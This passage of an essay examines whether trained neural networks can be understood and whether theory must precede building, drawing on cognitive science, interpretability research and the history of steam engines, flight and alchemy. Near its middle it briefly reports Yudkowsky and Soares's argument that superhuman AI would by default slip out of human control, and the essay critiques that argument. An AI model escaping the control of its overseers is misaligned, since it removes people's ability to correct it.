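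Children also pose a problem for the theorem, because they learn to speak and behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. Evolution may have given them brains with the right biases, but Dr Ingenia is free to use any method, including one with those biases built in. Anyone who explains children's learning this way therefore concedes that human behaviour may be learnable.

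To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour precisely enough to prove something about it, and nobody knows how to do that. They might instead look for some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can, for instance, encrypt a message with a secret key, and no one can learn to predict the result without the key. But this tells us little about ordinary thought, and Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need a hard-to-learn part that is interesting in itself. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. The claim that it is inevitable was one of those van Rooij and colleagues set out to refute, and they don't need the theorem to do so. Van Rooij still holds the stronger conclusion. In Radboud University's 2026 release,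 she says that however much companies spend on training, they "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

### The theorem and the systems of 2026

The theorem sets a very low standard, and van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet it. By the end of 2026, that claim was hard to reconcile with what AI systems could do. Suppose the situation is a page of text and the behaviour is the next word, chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000. If 50 of those words would be natural, random choice would pick one of them once in a thousand tries, while current language models do so nearly every time.

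Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complicated. No result at one level of complexity can refute such a theorem, but for the same reason the theorem can't show that a system fails at the level where people use it. Showing that the system goes wrong in an astronomical number of situations wouldn't establish this either, because the theorem's formula weights situations by how often they occur. With 100 binary digits there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, most of which will never occur.

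They also say that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This is good advice to a psychologist, because careful tests have often exposed differences that casual use had hidden. As a general claim, it risks becoming unfalsifiable, since any success could be dismissed on the grounds that the test was too easy.

The systems of 2026 do count against the claim that machine learning cannot produce anything with wide-ranging abilities. The same kind of model now writes software, holds conversations and does research in mathematics. These systems are weaker evidence that machines think as we do. The enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extraordinary achievement but not a very human one. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition as if the two went together, but their formula measures only whether a system does what people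 would do. A system could exceed human ability without doing what people would do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game.

If the theorem does not apply, the argument about the clocks is unaffected and matters more. The warning against inferring too much from a match is needed only if networks can match people, and the better they do so, the more tempting it is to think that they must work as we do. A network that behaved exactly like a person by different means could still fairly be called a "decoy", at least for a psychologist who took it for a model of the mind. But the network might still be intelligent, and its own algorithm might be worth understanding.

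### Whether networks are already understood

Guest has also argued against the idea that networks are mysterious. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from May, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) borrow "mysterianism" from philosophy, where it means the view that people cannot understand the mind. They think it absurd to say the same of machines. They argue that we know what a network is for and, because people designed and built it, how it is put together. We also know the mathematical function that its makers want it to approximate, because they supplied the inputs and the target outputs. In their view, talk of black boxes mainly helps companies sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

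The preprint is right that a system can be unpredictable without being mysterious. Its examples are pendulums and databases, which can behave in ways we can't predict or control, although experts understand them well enough. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, swings so erratically that no one can say where it will be in a few minutes, yet physicists understand it completely. It would also be a poor argument to say that a network might be conscious because nobody understands how it works.

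But the list of what we know leaves out the learned algorithm. In Marr's terms, it covers the physical form and the goal but not the level between them. The two adding networks described earlier match on everything in the preprint's list, so nobody could tell from it which one is the only one to get 3 plus −1 right.

Guest and her colleagues might answer that we also have the weights, and that with six of them anybody can work out the rest. They argue that a single unit does much the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a simple statistical method that everyone agrees we understand, and they ask why a thousand such units should be any different. But arrangements of simple parts can do things that none of the parts can. Someone who understands a transistor, and knows that a machine full of transistors sorts lists, still doesn't know whether it uses bubble sort or merge sort. Van Rooij and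 colleagues drew this lesson from sorting, and it applies to machines as much as to brains. If it applied only to brains, the two clocks would not be a counterexample.

The preprint does allow that we don't know what data a network has stored in compressed form. This is closer to the usual view than it may seem, because one way to compress data is to store a procedure that generates it. Instead of storing a million sums as a list, one could store a procedure for adding and work out each sum when needed. Asking how the network compressed its data therefore means asking which algorithm it learned.

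Some of the disagreement is about the word "understanding", as Guest and her colleagues say themselves. Engineers understand networks well enough to build them, but *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that society also needs an account of how a trained system works as a whole, for purposes such as safety. Being told that a network maps inputs to target outputs does little to help someone decide whether to trust it with medical advice.

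### Theories without trained networks

Van Rooij and Guest (2026) warn psychologists, some of whom have begun to use language models in place of human volunteers, that AI systems are neither minds nor theories of minds. The first claim relies on the Ingenia theorem and so shares its weakness. The second relies on the examples of the clocks and the tide tables, and also on the difference between a capacity and a task. A psychologist studies reasoning by giving people puzzles, but a model that solves the puzzles is not yet an account of reasoning, which people also use to plan a holiday or to guess why a friend is upset. McCloskey and Green reached the second conclusion much earlier, by different arguments.

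Van Rooij and Guest want psychology to use AI as it was often used in the early days of cognitive science, as a supply of concepts, proofs and simulations for developing theories. They reject "makeism", a term that van Rooij and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the beliefs that engineers can build a mind in a computer, that building one would be enough to explain it, and, in some versions, that nobody can explain a mind without building one. *Modern Alchemy* attributes this attitude to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described one kind of AI research as trying to "prove, through building, that you have figured out how the human mechanism works".

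A psychologist working this way would start by defining a capacity as a computational problem, with inputs and outputs, and then ask whether any mind could solve it. Suppose the theory is that people plan their errands by choosing the shortest route. Twenty errands can be done in more than two billion billion orders, and no known method is guaranteed to find the shortest route in a reasonable time as the list grows. So the theory is probably false as it stands. The psychologist might propose instead that people settle for a fairly short route, or that they find the shortest one only when the errands fall into a few neighbourhoods. Either change yields new predictions to test. Saying that people approximate the answer is not always enough, because some problems are hard even to approximate.

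This test is better at showing that a theory requires more than a mind can do than at finding the right theory. Van Rooij and colleagues admit that many theories will survive every such test and that the work is slow. They think it has to be slow because inventing theories is itself intractable, so no one can automate it. But this claim, too, is about the general problem, and we can infer little from it about any particular theory that a person or a machine might find.

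Those who make this argument still accept simulations that show whether a proposed mechanism could produce a certain behaviour, so long as nobody mistakes the simulation for the mind. A trained network can serve as such a simulation, and Coltheart accepted that one could refute his argument about reading aloud. We can therefore learn something from a network about what minds need, even when it is a very poor guide to what they actually do.

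## The argument that understanding must come before building

Guest and van Rooij want a theory of human minds, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted an account of intelligence in general. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he argued that researchers needed such an account before they tried to build an intelligent machine. When he wrote the essay, neural networks had achieved little beyond winning prizes for reading handwritten digits.

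The essay begins with a conversation. An enthusiast praises neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replies that if you are ignorant of something, "that is a fact about your state of mind", so it can't be the reason the network works. A network that reads digits would read them just as well if somebody explained it tomorrow. The enthusiast then suggests copying the brain neuron by neuron, since brains are the only things known to be intelligent. Yudkowsky answers that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly. You need the concept of lift, which explains how something can fly without being much like a bird. (Hot-air balloons are an awkward case, since their inventors thought the smoke held them up.)

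Yudkowsky lists five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence: run the best available neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain, wait for the internet to become complex enough to think, type in a vast number of common-sense facts, scan a brain and duplicate it, or rerun natural selection inside a computer. He compares such plans to hitting the problem with a really big rock. In his view, people resort to them because they can't see how intelligence works and conclude that nobody could. He likens these people to medieval alchemists, who memorised what acids do and complained that gold was hard to make, but didn't realise they were missing chemistry. An alchemist couldn't explain why a recipe should produce gold, and so had no right to expect it to. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of both the connectionists and the symbolic programmers they criticised,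 because neither could explain step by step how their methods would lead to intelligence.

He was right that ignorance does not improve a network, but the enthusiast could have argued instead that an engineer who writes every rule by hand can build only what she can specify. Gradient descent doesn't have this limit, so it may find procedures that no engineer could have written. The ignorance is still a drawback, but we may have to accept it to get a machine that works at all.

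### Whether such methods could work

The essay is better read as making three separate claims: that opaque methods will not reach intelligence, that they will not give us understanding, and that they give us no grounds for expecting the result to behave well. Readers often take it to say instead that nobody can build AI without understanding intelligence.

Yudkowsky wrote that the belief that one can build AI by opaque methods "is not necessarily false", and that duplicating a brain or simulating evolution "will eventually work", although the simulation might need a computer the size of the Moon. He gave no such assurance about neural networks. But natural selection produced intelligence without any understanding of it, and gradient descent is also a blind search that proceeds by small improvements. Once he had accepted that evolution would work, he had no reason in principle to rule out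 gradient descent. The open question was how much computing power it would need, which turned out to be much less than a computer the size of the Moon would provide.

Yudkowsky has since admitted that *GPT-4*, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, surprised him. In an interview that year with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* partly transcribes, he said he had expected several more discoveries like the transformer, the design behind modern language models, before anything looked like general intelligence. Instead, OpenAI had apparently taken much the same architecture as its previous model and used perhaps twenty times as much computing power, which was "not quite how I expected it to play out". He said GPT-4 had gone further than he had thought that approach could go, and when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said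 yes.

People still disagree about whether he made this argument. His defenders say he was attacking the bad argument that networks must be intelligent because they resemble brains, and that one can reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion. They point out that he never told the enthusiast that networks don't solve problems. His critics answer that the comparison with lift is about what people can build, not only about what they can build safely, and that the essay's tone left little doubt that he expected networks to fail. Some defenders add that, because he thought networks dangerous, he would have kept quiet if he had privately expected them to succeed. This defence deserves no weight, because it would fit anything he might have written.

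The defenders are right about the essay's wording, but the critics read its advice more accurately. Someone who followed it in 2008 would have looked for AI almost anywhere except in neural networks. In fairness to him, most people who knew the field would have done the same.

The people who built these systems also had more insight than the essay suggested. In the comments below it, Yudkowsky himself praised statistical learning because its researchers can often say "what kind of regularity the algorithm assumes and exploits". This insight into learning helped engineers choose architectures and learning rules, even though they could not say what algorithms the networks would learn. They were able to build intelligent machines with a partial understanding of learning and no theory of intelligence.

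The claim that such methods give no understanding is true of building a network, but not necessarily of studying it afterwards. Anthropic did not learn from training Claude how it does number theory, but Goodfire found the addition module in Llama by looking inside the model once it was working.

Yudkowsky's claim about behaviour has lasted best and is now central to his case. He told the enthusiast that even if the plan succeeded, "you wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it". In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* explain that modern AIs violate many assumptions people usually make about machines.

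The two adding networks, which give the same answers for positive numbers but not for all others, show why tests alone may not be enough. Looking at the second hidden unit would have revealed the fault in advance. Tests do give some grounds for confidence. A model that has answered a million ordinary questions politely will probably answer the next one politely too. But tests are a much weaker basis for predicting what the model will do in a situation unlike any of those tested, or when it is far more capable.

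But having no reason to expect good behaviour doesn't give us a reason to expect bad behaviour. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the book as arguing that if anyone builds superhuman AI, we will lose control of it by default. Our ignorance of how a network works can't establish this, because by Yudkowsky's own principle that ignorance is a fact about us and can't make the network clever or dangerous. He needs further premises, and he has offered some, mainly about the strange goals that training might produce.

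He has also complained that modern AI consists of "giant, inscrutable matrices", the tables of numbers that hold a network's weights. This suggests building AI out of something easier to read. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) replies that there is probably no better alternative, because most of the difficulty comes from what networks learn about a complicated world, and any other system that knew as much would be equally hard to follow. A reader objected that researchers who interpret networks are trying to translate them into a more abstract, readable form. If they can succeed, such a form exists, and people could have looked for it directly. That is true, but recognising a good procedure inside a working machine may be much easier than inventing it, just as most people can follow a proof that they could never have found.

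### A hash table in an alien computer

The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that looking inside a working machine is a poor way to find new concepts. In a 2024 dialogue, he imagines explorers who find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. They can watch its memory cells switch on and off, but they don't know what program it is running, and the program depends on an idea no human has had. To make the problem concrete, he replaces the alien idea with a human one, the hash table, and imagines an investigator called Green who has never heard of anything like it.

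A hash table lets a computer find an item without searching for it. Suppose a program stores four people's phone numbers in a table with eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. It adds up the alphabet positions of the letters in a name, divides the sum by 8, and uses the remainder as the slot number. For ANN the sum is 1 + 14 + 14 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 5, so Ann's number goes in slot 5. To find it again, the program repeats the calculation and goes straight there. BOB goes in slot 3. DAN also gives 3, which is called a collision, so the program puts Dan's number in the next free slot, 4. EVE goes in slot 0.

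Some programs also alter the calculation using a random number, called a seed, that they choose each time they start. Suppose that on the next run the first letter of each name counts three times. The sum for ANN becomes 3 + 14 + 14 = 31, and Ann's number goes in slot 7. BOB now gives 7 as well, but that slot is taken, so Bob's number wraps round to slot 0.

| Slot | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
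| 0 | Eve | Bob |
| 1 | empty | empty |
| 2 | empty | Eve |
| 3 | Bob | Dan |
| 4 | Dan | empty |
| 5 | Ann | empty |
| 6 | empty | empty |
| 7 | empty | Ann |

The program has stored the same four numbers by the same method, but all four have moved and a different pair of names has collided. The computer may also have put the whole table in another part of its memory. If the table gets too full, the program will build a bigger one and move everything again. Green can see only many cells switching on and off, not the names or slot numbers.

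An expert might still work out what was happening by looking for the sudden move to a bigger table, or for items that land one slot away from where they should be. Green has no reason to look for either. Benson-Tilsen contrasts this with Michael Faraday's work on electricity and magnetism. Faraday could hold magnets and wires and arrange them however he liked, so what he observed was close to what he wanted to understand. Someone looking at memory cells sees the hash table only indirectly, mixed up with the details of one particular run.

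Green would naturally respond by keeping only the ideas that soon helped to predict the memory cells. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would make the right idea harder to reach. Suppose it occurred to Green that the computer might calculate an item's location from the item itself. This is the central idea of a hash table, but it would predict very little until Green had also thought of collisions, seeds and resizing. Green would probably drop the idea before getting that far.

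Benson-Tilsen advises leaving the alien machine and programming an ordinary computer to do something difficult. Green might need to run a slow calculation on a list of a million items, only 100,000 of them different, without repeating any calculation. Comparing each item with all the earlier results would take tens of billions of comparisons, while a hash table would need only a few million steps. Anyone who had to wait for the slow version would have a good reason to invent the fast one, and would then know what to look for in the alien machine. Similarly, a person can learn addition without touching a calculator and come to understand much of what happens inside one.

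The dialogue points out a loophole in this advice. Green could run gradient descent until it produced a program that did the job. The program might contain a hash table, but Green would understand no more than before. To understand hash tables in Benson-Tilsen's sense, Green would need to be able to do things like rebuild one from scratch, adapt the idea to another purpose, or explain it to someone else.

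His argument therefore differs slightly from Yudkowsky's. In the story, Green learns the concept by building things, and learns nothing from building only when an automatic search does the designing. This is a good argument for programming by hand, but it does not show that people must understand a thing before they build it.

Benson-Tilsen believes thinking is the equivalent, for minds, of programming a computer. He wants researchers to use their own minds much as biologists use laboratory animals. They would think hard about difficult things, observe how they think, deliberately change how they do it, and look for principles that explain what minds can do. The principles should explain, for instance, how people reprogram themselves and keep caring about something after their whole picture of the world has changed. The deliberate changes matter because we hardly notice the parts of our thinking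 that never vary. He believes psychologists abandoned introspection because they feared it wasn't objective.

This proposal is weaker than the argument that leads to it. When Green has a bad idea about programming, the program runs slowly or gives wrong answers, but a person with a bad idea about her own thinking may never find out. Fluent readers can't tell by introspection whether they read aloud by one route or two, which is partly why psychologists had to use experiments and networks to argue about it. Introspection also reveals only human minds, so principles drawn from it might not hold for any others.

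Benson-Tilsen's objection to ordinary science is that it would take too long, not that it would fail. He has said that research on language, for example, might belong in a plan to understand minds in 300 years but not in a 30-year plan. One reply is that even shallow descriptions speed up the search for deep ones. Naturalists before Darwin had no good theory of where species came from, but Darwin would have had a much harder time developing one without their concept of a species.

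### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had already run a real experiment much like Benson-Tilsen's imaginary one. They studied the 6502, a 1970s chip that powered the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring, and written a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so they recorded about ten seconds of each one starting up. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip, whose workings they already knew.

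Neuroscientists often find out what part of a brain does by seeing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, about as many made no difference, 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, and a game fails without it if the game needs that circuit while starting up. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong* because disabling it stops only that game.

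The other methods also found real patterns. Some transistors switched more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, as some neurons in the visual system do, but Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, though these were by-products of the computation. Another method looks for causes by testing whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

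Their most ambitious analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Two of these matched the two phases of the clock that synchronizes the chip, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, but they did not reveal how the chip works. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to the circuits that carry it out. Those circuits contain adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this organization, which electrical engineering students learn.

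The experiment supports Benson-Tilsen's claim that even complete data may not give you the concepts you need to make sense of it. Jonas and Kording agree that better theories would have helped, and say that if they had known about the adders, "we could have searched for them". But they had used the methods in a fairly simple-minded way, to test how neuroscientists normally work. They thought better experiments would also have helped, particularly if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was carrying out.

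Suppose the chip had been doing only addition instead of running *Donkey Kong*. In binary, 1 + 2 needs no carrying, but 1 + 1 and 3 + 1 do. If removing a transistor spoils 1 + 1 and 3 + 1 but not 1 + 2, the transistor probably belongs to the circuit for carrying. This finding would be far more informative than knowing which transistors stop *Donkey Kong*. However, nobody would choose those three sums without already knowing about binary numbers and carrying, so the better experiment still depends on having some of the right concepts.

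### Where the missing concepts might come from

Researchers who study trained networks have much more freedom than Green. Benson-Tilsen imagines also giving the investigator the whole memory and the processor, to make the story more like mechanistic interpretability. But nobody in the story may use the computer normally, by typing something in and seeing what happens, and he admits that this restriction is artificial. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an opportunity to study artificial minds with "a level of access and control" that biology does not permit. A researcher can give a network any input, change the activity of any unit, and retrain it on different data.

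With that much freedom, Green could fix the seed, store one name, erase it and store it again. The same cells would change each time. Green could then store ten names, or a million, and time how long the computer took to find one of them. It would take about as long with a million names as with ten. This would puzzle anyone who thought the computer had to search, because searching a million names should take far longer. The computer must therefore have another way to locate a name, and Green could fairly easily go on to the idea that it calculates the location from the name itself.

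An anomaly like this can lead people to a new concept. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob makes a similar argument from the history of physics in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*. He says there that he agrees with only about half of Benson-Tilsen's dialogue. Vaintrob compares the physical world to an alien computer whose workings were nothing like what people expected. Physicists reverse-engineered much of it, partly by deep thought but mostly by adjusting old theories to fit new measurements.

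Vaintrob's main example is quantum mechanics. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that energy comes in separate amounts. Over the next 25 years physicists developed rules about which orbits an electron may occupy. The rules fitted many experiments, but everyone could see they didn't really make sense. Then Werner Heisenberg arranged quantities from this theory in tables, which led to a single account of many separate results. Vaintrob concludes that a sloppy theory can be worth having if it fits the facts a little better than the last one, and that physicists have often reached the same theory from quite different starting points.

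The example also gives Benson-Tilsen some support. The anomalies showed physicists that they needed a new idea, but some of the material for it came from earlier work on problems unrelated to atoms. Heisenberg's tables were matrices, which mathematicians had developed in the nineteenth century.

Physics may also be an unusually easy case. Readers of Vaintrob's essay pointed out that physicists can collect almost unlimited data and check their theories quickly. One added that physicists can usually work out what a large system will do from the behaviour of its parts, which is much harder in biology or economics. Data collection and testing are even easier with neural networks, since an experiment on one may take minutes and can be repeated exactly. It is much less clear that a network's behaviour can be worked out from that of its parts. Vaintrob is optimistic, and thinks research on networks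 is in some respects already past the stage that physics had reached just before Heisenberg.

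## The argument that explanation follows building

In December 2017, machine-learning researchers had their own argument about building without understanding. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a ten-year-old paper that had stood up well. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises the complaint as being that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but they understood very poorly.

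Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was directing AI research at Facebook, answered the next day, according to Synced (2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers' inventions have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", as with the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple things and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice. He also thought the demand for theory had already done harm. For more than ten years, he argued, the field preferred methods that came with proofs to neural networks, which worked well in many situations, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed. He wrote that blaming engineers for the missing theory was like criticising James Watt, who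 improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who explained it.

Rahimi and Recht had asked for less than LeCun supposed. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical methods speed up research, and said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that people who were good at building networks could pass on what they knew. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that the rigour they wanted was mainly controlled experiments like those of physicists, instead of "trying things until they work". Both sides accepted that building could come before theory, but they disagreed about whether the field was doing enough to explain the machines that worked. Seven years later, Kolter (2024), in *Is this really science?*, was still offering "a lukewarm defense of alchemy".

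LeCun's list does not support the claim that explanation "almost always" follows building. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, several years before anyone built an electronic one. But people who hope to learn from networks need only the weaker claim that building has sometimes led to theory, and some idea of when it does.

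### What Carnot learned from steam engines

The steam engine is the best of LeCun's examples. Thomas Newcomen built his first engine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. According to the Science Museum Group's *Newcomen Atmospheric Engine*, the theory of this engine came directly from the experiments of seventeenth-century scientists, who had shown that the atmosphere has weight and can do work. Some theory therefore came before the engine. But nobody had a theory of how heat produces motion, and engineers improved the engine for more than a century without one. Watt found that it wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after every stroke, and in the 1760s he designed an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel.

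Carnot, a French military engineer, complained in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824) that attempts to improve steam engines were "still directed almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work one could get from a given amount of heat, and whether air or alcohol vapour might do better than steam. He could not have found out just by examining existing engines, since somebody might always invent a better one. He therefore looked for principles that would apply to "all imaginable heat-engines".

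To find them, he ignored the boiler, the valves and the steam. That left a hot body, a cold body, and some substance that expands and contracts as its temperature changes. Carnot saw that the cold body matters as much as the fire, because the steam would never condense if everything were as hot as the furnace. He also saw that engines waste heat whenever it passes directly from something hot to something colder without making anything expand. The work it could have done is then permanently lost.

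Carnot's ideal engine never wastes heat in this way. Air in a cylinder expands while it touches the hot body, then keeps expanding without touching either body until it is as cool as the cold one. The piston then compresses the air, first while the air touches the cold body and then while it touches neither, until it is as hot as it was at the start. The engine can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

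This gave Carnot his proof. Suppose the ideal engine does 100 units of work with a certain amount of heat, and somebody invents an engine that does 120 with the same heat. We could use 100 of the 120 units to run the ideal engine backwards, which would return all the heat to the hot body and leave 20 units of work over. We could then repeat the cycle indefinitely, gaining 20 units each time. Carnot took it as established that such perpetual motion is impossible, so the better engine cannot exist. The proof depends only on how much work the better engine does, so it covers every possible design and substance, including those nobody has thought of yet.

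The proof contained a mistake. Carnot believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, which passed through an engine as water passes through a mill, and that all of it reached the cold body. In fact, some of the heat turns into work. Erlichson (1999), in *Sadi Carnot, 'Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics'*, writes that the conclusion follows on either view of heat. This is right, but the modern view requires an extra premise. Suppose the better engine takes 300 units of heat from the hot body:

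| | Hot body | Cold body | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better engine | loses 300 | gains 180 | produces 120 |
| Ideal engine running backwards | gains 300 | loses 200 | uses 100 |
| Both together | no change | loses 20 | 20 left over |

The extra work now comes from the cold body's heat, so the conservation of energy does not forbid it. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied the missing premise, now called the second law of thermodynamics. In one version, no engine can keep producing work just by cooling a single body. With this premise, Carnot's result holds. The largest fraction of the heat that any engine can turn into work is (T₁ − T₂)/T₁, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies, measured from absolute zero. If these are 450 and 300 degrees, the limit is one third, which the ideal engine in the table achieves.

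Thermodynamics later explained chemical reactions and stars as well as engines. It also helped engineers, and in 1893 Rudolf Diesel published an engine design based on Carnot's cycle. But having engines did not guarantee any of this. Carnot's contemporaries ignored his book, and Erlichson guesses that they did so because they thought of him as an engineer, not a scientist. Some of Carnot's best ideas also came from sources other than engines. Scientists had used thermometers for more than a century, and the rule against perpetual motion came from mechanics, which his father had written about.

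### What the Wright brothers knew

LeCun cites the aeroplane as a machine that was built before its theory existed, while Yudkowsky used flight to argue the opposite. The history of flight partly supports both views.

Around 1900, engineers calculated lift as k × S × V² × C, where S is the wing's area, V is its speed through the air, and C depends on its shape and angle. The constant k, which gives the pressure of moving air, had a standard value of 0.005 (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour) that dated from the eighteenth century. Wilbur and Orville Wright took their values of C from a table by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of dozens of miniature metal wings. They also concluded that k was nearer 0.0033, which meant that the usual formula overestimated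 lift by about 50%. Their next glider, designed from their own figures, flew well, and they added an engine in 1903.

The Wrights could calculate how much lift a wing would give, but they did not know why it gave any. At about the same time, the mathematicians Martin Kutta, in 1902, and Nikolai Zhukovsky, in 1906, were working that out by relating lift to circulation, a measure of how much faster the air moves above the wing than below it. For each metre of wing, the lift is the density of the air times the speed of flight times the circulation. Aeroplanes therefore flew before their designers had an explanation of lift. But the Wrights already had the concept of lift, which George Cayley had separated from the problem of propulsion about a century earlier, and they knew exactly what to measure.

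Simon and colleagues use flight as a precedent for their own science of networks. They say aeroplanes came from trial and error and inspiration from nature, and point out that the resulting theory later helped explain how birds fly. This makes the Wrights sound more like alchemists than they were, because their wind tunnel tests were much closer to the simple experiments that Rahimi asked for.

### Why alchemy took so long

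Rahimi's comparison to alchemy was only partly an insult. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that alchemy worked, and that alchemists invented metallurgy, dyes, medicines and ways of making glass. But they practised for well over a thousand years without arriving at a theory of the chemical elements. Others had trouble repeating their work because many alchemists hid their recipes in code and their ingredients were often impure.

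Some alchemists measured carefully. In the seventeenth century Jan Baptist van Helmont planted a 5-pound willow in 200 pounds of dried soil and watered it for five years. The tree then weighed 169 pounds, and the soil had lost about two ounces. He concluded that the wood had come from water alone. He had left out the air, from which the tree had taken its carbon. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier heated metals in sealed vessels and showed that the metal gained the weight that the air lost. Alchemists had owned balances for centuries, but they had not known that they needed to weigh the air.

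Cryptography had a similar history, and Windows on Theory likens its early period to alchemy too. People made and broke ciphers for centuries before Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy in the 1940s. They had working ciphers but no precise idea of what a cipher should achieve. Researchers who want a theory of intelligence have a similar problem, because they do not agree on what intelligence is.

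### An idea that went from spacecraft to psychology

In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Murray describes an engineering method that people later used to explain the mind. In 1960 Rudolf Kálmán proposed a filter for tracking a moving object from imperfect measurements. It predicts where the object should be, compares the prediction with the latest measurement, and estimates a position between the two, closer to whichever is more reliable.

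Suppose a spacecraft's computer predicts that it has travelled 100 kilometres, with an uncertainty (measured as a variance) of 4. An instrument measures 103 kilometres, with a variance of 2. The filter moves its estimate 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds, of the way from the prediction to the measurement, to 102. The new variance is 4 × (1 − 2/3), or about 1.3, so the combined estimate is more precise than either source alone. The computer then needs to store only this estimate and its variance. That suited the NASA engineers who were planning flights around the Moon, because an older method needed measurements in regular batches, which would have kept the crew busy.

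In 1995, cognitive scientists at MIT found that a Kalman filter best accounted for how people behaved when they moved their arms in the dark. In 2007, theorists proposed a circuit of neurons that could do the calculation. There is still no conclusive evidence of such a circuit in the brain, so the filter may be the wrong mechanism. Even then, it would help explain why a person in the dark should combine a prediction with sensation from the arm, because any system with unreliable senses can do better that way.

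Murray also quotes the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, who wrote in 1988 that in studying the brain "we must know what to look for in order to recognize it". This is very close to Benson-Tilsen's complaint about the alien computer, but Lettvin drew the opposite conclusion. He thought even a crude working machine was worth having, because it shows how somebody could design a process like the one in the brain.

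The Kalman filter is a better precedent for engineering in general than for trained networks. Kálmán derived it mathematically, and the engineers who used it knew how it worked, so psychologists could take the idea and test it on people. Nobody can do that with an algorithm that gradient descent found until someone works out what the algorithm is.

### Whether networks meet the same conditions

Where building led to theory, people could measure the quantities that mattered and reason about a simplified ideal case. They found regularities that held across many different machines, and at least some of them wanted to find principles, not just build a better machine. Neural networks meet some of these conditions better than others.

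Neural networks do best on measurement, because researchers can record everything that happens inside a network during training. But van Helmont's willow shows that one can measure a great deal and still miss something essential. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has found a simple way to characterise the data that networks learn from, even though anyone with access can read every example. There is also no measure of intelligence as useful as temperature was to Carnot. The loss is precise, but it measures only success at the training task.

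Idealised networks also exist, and some are simple enough to solve exactly. Simon and colleagues compare these to the hydrogen atom, which physicists solved before larger atoms. But it is difficult to simplify one part of a network without changing the others. Recht points out that engineers adjust their architectures until gradient descent works well on them, so a method that reduces training error faster can produce a network that does worse on new examples. A researcher who replaces the learning rule may need a new architecture as well, whereas Carnot could replace steam with air without changing the rest of his argument.

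Different kinds of networks do share regularities, and current theories of training are based on them. But almost all of these networks learn by gradient descent, and many have nearly the same design, so a pattern found in a thousand of them may hold for intelligence in general or only for networks built and trained this way. Carnot proved his limit for an arbitrary engine rather than inferring it from a survey of engines, and nobody has yet proved anything as informative about an arbitrary intelligent system.

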